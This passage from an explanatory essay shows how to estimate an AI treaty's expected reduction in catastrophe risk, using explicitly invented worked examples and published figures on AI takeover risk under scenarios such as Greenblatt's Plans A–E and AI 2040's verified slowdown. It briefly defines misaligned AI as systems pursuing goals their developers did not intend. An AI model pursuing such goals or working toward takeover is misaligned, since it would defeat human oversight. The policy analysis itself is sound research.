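A forecaster who estimates every link carefully can still get the wrong answer by picturing different treaties for different links. The table uses invented numbers to compare a light treaty, with self-reporting and occasional visits, and an intrusive one that gives inspectors continuous access to data centres. Effectiveness is 50% throughout, and detection is a backup for compliance.

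| | Light treaty | Intrusive treaty | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Compliance, given adoption | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Detection, if a party cheats | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Rules hold up, given adoption | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| Chance of success | 10.5% | 4.9% | 14.6% |

The last column takes adoption from the light treaty and everything else from the intrusive one. The resulting 14.6% is higher than either treaty's chance of success. This mistake is easy to make when the estimates come from different people, who may each be right about a different treaty. A diplomat who gives a treaty a 30% chance of adoption may be thinking of a short text with few obligations, while an engineer who puts detection at 80% may be assuming full access to every site.

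The remedy is to specify the treaty's terms before estimating any link. The forecaster needs to know at least which states must join, what the treaty limits, what inspectors may see and who pays for the inspections. Giving a short written summary of these terms to everyone who supplies a probability would prevent most of the confusion.

With the text fixed, the forecaster can ask whether stricter inspections are worth the lower chance of adoption. In the example, stricter inspections raise the chance that the rules hold up from 70% to 97%, so the intrusive treaty would be as likely to succeed as the light one if its chance of adoption were about 22%. If that chance were 10%, it would be less likely to succeed than the light treaty even if its rules were certain to be effective. But negotiators could also redesign the treaty to protect more secrets, as the missile treaty did. The new version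 might have a 25% chance of adoption, 80% compliance and 65% detection. It would succeed 11.6% of the time, slightly more often than the light treaty.

When nobody knows which text negotiators will propose, the forecaster should calculate the chance of success for each possible text and average the results. If the light and intrusive treaties are equally likely to be proposed, the chance of success is 7.7%. Averaging each link across the two texts and then combining the averages gives 8.7%, which is too high because it ignores the negative dependence. Of the futures with a treaty in force, three quarters have the light one, so the probability of compliance given adoption is 59%, not the 67.5% that a simple average gives. If negotiators later weaken the inspections to win a signature, the forecaster has to revise the estimates for compliance and detection as well as adoption.

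## From chance of success to expected risk reduction: a complete estimate

A treaty's value depends on its chance of success and on how much danger there would be without it, and the same event can change both. After an AI crisis, governments might be more likely to ratify a treaty. They might also license developers, stop risky projects and watch their own laboratories more closely even if no treaty existed. The treaty would then be more likely to succeed but would have less danger left to remove.

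Expected risk reduction accounts for both effects. It is the number of percentage points by which the prospect of a treaty lowers the chance of catastrophe, averaged over all futures.

### Estimating by scenario

To calculate expected risk reduction, a forecaster divides the future into a few scenarios that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. The forecaster makes separate estimates for each scenario and averages across them only at the end. Each scenario needs seven numbers: its probability, the four links, the risk of catastrophe without a treaty, and the risk that would remain if the treaty succeeded.

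With w for the scenario's probability, S for the chance that the treaty succeeds in it, R for the no-treaty risk and L for the remaining risk, each scenario contributes:

w × S × (R − L)

The expected reduction is the sum of these contributions. Scenarios are worth separating when they differ in something that shifts several of the estimates at once, as a crisis might. Separating them by who hosts the next summit would add seven more guesses, and the forecaster would probably learn nothing from it.

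### The crisis example in full

The earlier crisis example already supplies the links, with detection as a backup. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe without a treaty is 10% after a crisis, because frightened governments take precautions anyway, and 20% otherwise. A successful treaty leaves a risk of 2% in both cases. (All of these numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.)

| | Crisis | No crisis |
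|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 25% | 75% |
| States adopt the treaty | 50% | 10% |
| Rules hold up, given adoption | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 96% | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 64% |
| Rules are effective | 80% | 40% |
| Treaty succeeds (S) | 0.50 × 0.96 × 0.80 = 38.4% | 0.10 × 0.64 × 0.40 = 2.56% |
| Risk removed by success (R − L) | 10 − 2 = 8 points | 20 − 2 = 18 points |
| Expected reduction within the scenario | 3.07 points | 0.46 points |
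| Contribution to the total | 0.25 × 3.07 = 0.77 points | 0.75 × 0.46 = 0.35 points |

The contributions, 0.768 and 0.3456, add up to about 1.11 percentage points. Without any treaty, the average risk is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20, or 17.5%, so the prospect of a treaty lowers it to about 16.4%.

A forecaster who assumed independence would multiply the 7.5% chance of success by the average reduction of 15.5 points (17.5 − 2) and get an expected reduction of 1.16 points. Dependence between the links raises the chance of success to 11.5%, but the expected reduction is slightly lower because the average success removes only 9.7 points. Five out of six successes follow a crisis, when there is less danger to remove.

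Multiplying the correct 11.5% chance of success by 15.5 gives 1.79 points, which is 60% too high because it leaves out the negative covariance between the treaty's success and the amount of danger it removes.

This changes the hypothetical funding decision again. The alternative policy had a 10% chance of bringing the same benefit. If that chance is the same with or without a crisis, the alternative lowers the risk by 10% of 15.5 points, or 1.55 points. The treaty is more likely to succeed than the alternative but lowers the risk less on average.

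### What a failed treaty costs

So far the example treats a failed treaty as harmless. That is reasonable if negotiations collapse before anyone has given anything up, but a treaty that fails after adoption can leave the world worse off. Governments may have relaxed their own controls because they trusted it, or a state that kept the rules may fall behind one that cheated.

Let F be the extra risk from an adopted treaty that fails. This reduces each scenario's contribution to expected risk reduction by w × (A − S) × F, where A is the chance of adoption and A − S is the chance that states adopt the treaty and it fails. Suppose F is 5 points in both scenarios, which is also an invented figure.

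The chance that states adopt a treaty that then fails, A − S, is 50 − 38.4 = 11.6% after a crisis and 10 − 2.56 = 7.44% without one. Weighting these by the 25% chance of a crisis and the 75% chance of none gives 0.25 × 11.6 + 0.75 × 7.44 = 2.9 + 5.58 = 8.48% of all futures. At 5 points per failure, this lowers the expected risk reduction by 0.0848 × 5 = 0.42 points, from 1.11 to 0.69.

Under independence, states adopt a treaty that fails in 20 − 7.5 = 12.5% of futures, which lowers the expected reduction by 0.625 points, from 1.1625 to about 0.54. Dependence is now an advantage because adoption has a 20% chance in both calculations, so any increase in the chance of success reduces the chance of a failed treaty by the same amount.

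Almost all of the remaining value lies in the crisis scenario. After a crisis, the prospect of a treaty lowers the risk by 2.49 points. Without a crisis, it lowers the risk by only 0.09 points, and would raise it if failure added more than about 6 points. With these inputs, a government could reasonably prepare a text in advance and press for ratification only once others were alarmed.

The assumption that a crisis lowers the no-treaty risk may be wrong. A crisis might happen because AI models have become more dangerous, and governments might respond by racing harder, as some official reactions to the 2026 incidents suggest. If the no-treaty risk is instead 20% after a crisis and 10% otherwise, success removes 18 points after a crisis and 8 without one, so the expected reduction is 0.25 × 0.384 × 18 + 0.75 × 0.0256 × 8, or 1.88 points. The average no-treaty risk is then 12.5%, so a forecaster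 who assumed independence would get 0.075 × 10.5, or 0.79 points. The expected harm from failure stays the same, 0.42 and 0.625.

| Expected reduction, in percentage points | Independence assumed | Crisis model |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis lowers no-treaty risk, failure harmless | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Crisis lowers no-treaty risk, failure adds 5 points | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Crisis raises no-treaty risk, failure harmless | 0.79 | 1.88 |
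| Crisis raises no-treaty risk, failure adds 5 points | 0.16 | 1.46 |

In the last row, the treaty looks almost worthless if we assume independence, but its estimated value is nine times as high under the crisis model. Assuming independence makes hardly any difference in the first row. Because the links are identical in both rows, we can't tell how much dependence matters to the treaty's value without estimating what would happen without a treaty.

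Two scenarios may also be too few. After a crisis, the governments that ratify could be the ones that would have been most careful anyway. If the no-treaty risk were 6% in the crisis futures with a treaty and 14% in the other crisis futures, it would still average 10%, but success would remove only 4 points. The expected reduction in the first row would then fall from 1.11 to 0.73. A forecaster who suspects such a difference should estimate the no-treaty risk for futures in which states ratify, by imagining the same governments without the treaty.

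### Published estimates that work by scenario

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios that differ in how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D relies on a small team inside a largely uninterested company, and under Plan E, hardly anyone makes an effort.

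Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. After considering how likely and how risky each plan was, Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The plan with the lowest risk is therefore not necessarily the best one to work on.

The 68-point gap in risk between Plans A and E does not measure the effect of a treaty alone, because the political will that makes international cooperation possible would probably also lead to stricter companies and better-funded safety research. To isolate the treaty's effect, a forecaster would have to estimate the risk in a world with Plan A's political will but no treaty.

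The AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit, used the same name for a much more detailed proposal in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends, rather than predicts, that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan happens.

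In one of the plan's supplements, Eli Lifland compares it with other strategies. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his figures. The table below gives the risk of a takeover under each strategy, which is 100% minus Lifland's estimated chance of avoiding one. His estimates are medians over good and bad implementations and assume that the United States attempts each strategy from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely the strategy is to happen.

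| Strategy | Risk of takeover | Chance of happening |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

The 3–15% for Plan A differs from the 5–20% that 80,000 Hours gives, perhaps because the second range includes similar plans. Lifland's 28% is well above Kokotajlo's 15%, perhaps because takeover and total catastrophe are different events, or because the two men disagree. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

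By this table's estimates, the expected risk reduction depends heavily on what Plan A replaces. If the United States would otherwise race, an agreement lowers the risk by 75 − 28 = 47 points. Since an agreement has a 3–15% chance of happening, the expected reduction is between 1.4 and 7.1 points. If the United States would otherwise regulate its own companies, an agreement lowers the risk by 27 points, and the expected reduction is between 0.8 and 4.1 points.

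Kokotajlo has given a reason to prefer the second comparison. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that he possibly regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He thinks a deal is more likely once the United States has started to implement a good version of it at home. Domestic regulation would make adoption more likely and lower the no-treaty risk, as the crisis does in the first half of the worked example. An estimate that raises the chance of adoption for this reason should also lower the no-treaty risk.

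The authors also disagree much more about the danger of racing than about the danger under Plan A. Hamamoto reports that their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover run from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. Replacing a race with an agreement would therefore raise that chance by at least 60 percentage points according to Kokotajlo's estimates, but by at most 26 according to Greenblatt's. To combine such views, a reader should calculate each author's expected risk reduction and then average the results, because averaging the inputs first would leave out their covariance. Greenblatt's earlier figures are not an independent check on the plan's figures, because he is one of the plan's six authors.

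*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another of the plan's authors, gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% with a crude slowdown that can't distinguish safety research from other research, and 20% with no slowdown. Lifland's corresponding figure for Plan A is only 42%. The two authors may disagree, but they are also estimating different things, because Lifland includes poor implementations. Multiplying the 95% by the chance of adoption would leave out the risk that governments sign but then fail to carry out the plan well.

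The same post cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. It also gives a risk of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. The post doesn't say how much these two dangers overlap. The chance that an agreement avoids both is about 50% if every threatening covert project also breaks or significantly degrades the deal, 30% if the two never coincide, and 40% if they are independent. Independence seems a poor assumption, because the discovery of a covert project is an obvious reason for a deal to end.

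### When a deal collapses after compute has grown

Plan A restricts new algorithms but lets countries keep building data centres, partly because more computing power lets developers use safer, less efficient methods. Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this could make a collapse of the plan very dangerous. Once AI can automate AI research, progress could accelerate sharply in an intelligence explosion, and the chips accumulated during the pause would speed it up.

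Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two such steps, so an explosion after a collapse in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and one after a collapse in 2040 about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

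The harm from a treaty's collapse depends on the risk without a deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one can add no more than 1 percentage point. If the no-deal risk was 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, a collapse could add far more. F can't exceed 100% − R, so the 5 points in the worked example should vary with each person's estimate of R.

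McCluskey (2026), in *Plan A, by AI-2040*, doubts that speed is a major cause of the risk. Researchers would learn more about aligning AI while the deal lasted, which would make a later explosion less risky, and people and AI systems would have some influence over how fast it went. McCluskey is uncertain how risky it is to let compute grow. A LessWrong commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected to the arithmetic because some experiments take a week however many chips are available, so extra compute can't produce a year of progress in a day.

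The objection about experiments makes the 600-fold figure hard to believe, but a much smaller acceleration could still be dangerous. McCluskey's point about preparation applies only if the deal lasts long enough for the research to succeed. The main worry is that the deal collapses after three years, with a hundred times the compute and little progress on alignment.

The plan's remedy is to destroy the compute built since the deal if the deal breaks down, which would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country would also hold switches that could disable the other's chips.

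Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the compute within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here discourage a government from destroying a cheat's data centres, since it would lose its own. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the government would eventually have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, which by then could be most of the physical economy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests.

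The remedy is a backup link, and it has the weakness of any backup that shares a cause with what it protects. A deal is most likely to collapse when leaders have stopped fearing AI, and those are the leaders least willing to wreck their economies over it. Suppose that a failed treaty adds 10 points of risk if the new compute survives and nothing if governments destroy it. An even chance of destruction gives the 5 points used earlier. If governments would go through with it in only 20% of actual collapses, the average cost is 8 points, and the expected reduction in the worked example falls from 0.69 to 0.44. (These numbers are invented too.)

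The remedy may also make adoption less likely. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that leaders would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy, particularly because the rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Experts might disagree about whether a dangerous training run had begun, whereas a missile launch shows up on radar. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the status quo even without such a procedure. This reply defends the deal's merits but does not address whether anyone would sign it.

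Based on the published figures, a collapsed deal would still usually be better than a race. If half of all deals break down or degrade, and the average risk under Plan A is 28%, the average risk after a breakdown is at most 56%, and it is that high only if the surviving deals carry no risk. Lifland's figure for racing is 75%. This check combines two authors' estimates, which presumably include some benefit from the remedy. A reader who agrees with Davidson that governments wouldn't use the remedy should raise the 28%.

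Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite policy, freezing the construction of chips and data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly. This would leave less compute available if the treaty collapsed, and governments could build more later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy what they had. But new algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and progress through algorithms is probably less safe. A less effective treaty can still be the better choice if its failure does less harm. In the worked example, a treaty whose failure did no harm would be worth as much as the original even if its effectiveness fell from 80% to 50% after a crisis and from 40% to 25% otherwise.

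### Checks for judging someone else's estimate

A published estimate should, first of all, apply to a fixed treaty text. "Plan A or something like it" covers both deals that require destroying compute and deals that don't, which differ in their chances of adoption and in what happens if they fail.

The assumptions behind each probability also matter. If a forecaster would change a figure for compliance on learning that China had ratified, that figure is unconditional. Another mistake is to add steps that an input already covers. Lifland's 28% includes badly run versions of Plan A, so multiplying Plan A's benefit by a further chance of compliance would count some failures twice.

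An estimate of a treaty's benefit should state what would happen without the treaty. The estimated benefit of Plan A differs by almost a factor of two depending on whether it replaces a race or domestic regulation. The governments being compared should have the same worries and the same leaders with or without the treaty. Some forecasts, such as ControlAI's, don't include an estimate of how far the risk would fall.

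Many estimates leave out failure costs, which amounts to setting them at zero. If the forecaster gives no figure, a reader can calculate how large the cost would have to be to cancel the benefit. In the version of the worked example in which a crisis lowers the no-treaty risk, that cost is 1.1136 ÷ 0.0848, or about 13 points. Someone convinced by Davidson's warning might think 13 points quite possible for a treaty that let compute grow a hundredfold.

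A forecaster should report a range alongside the single estimate, calculated by changing the assumptions that matter most. The estimate here is 0.69 points if the chance of a crisis is 25%, but 0.33 if the chance is 10% and 1.29 if it is 50%. Reversing the effect of a crisis on the no-treaty risk gives 1.46, and if failure adds 15 points of risk, the result is −0.16. Reporting only the middle of this range would hide both the possibility that the treaty does harm and the assumption a critic would need to challenge.
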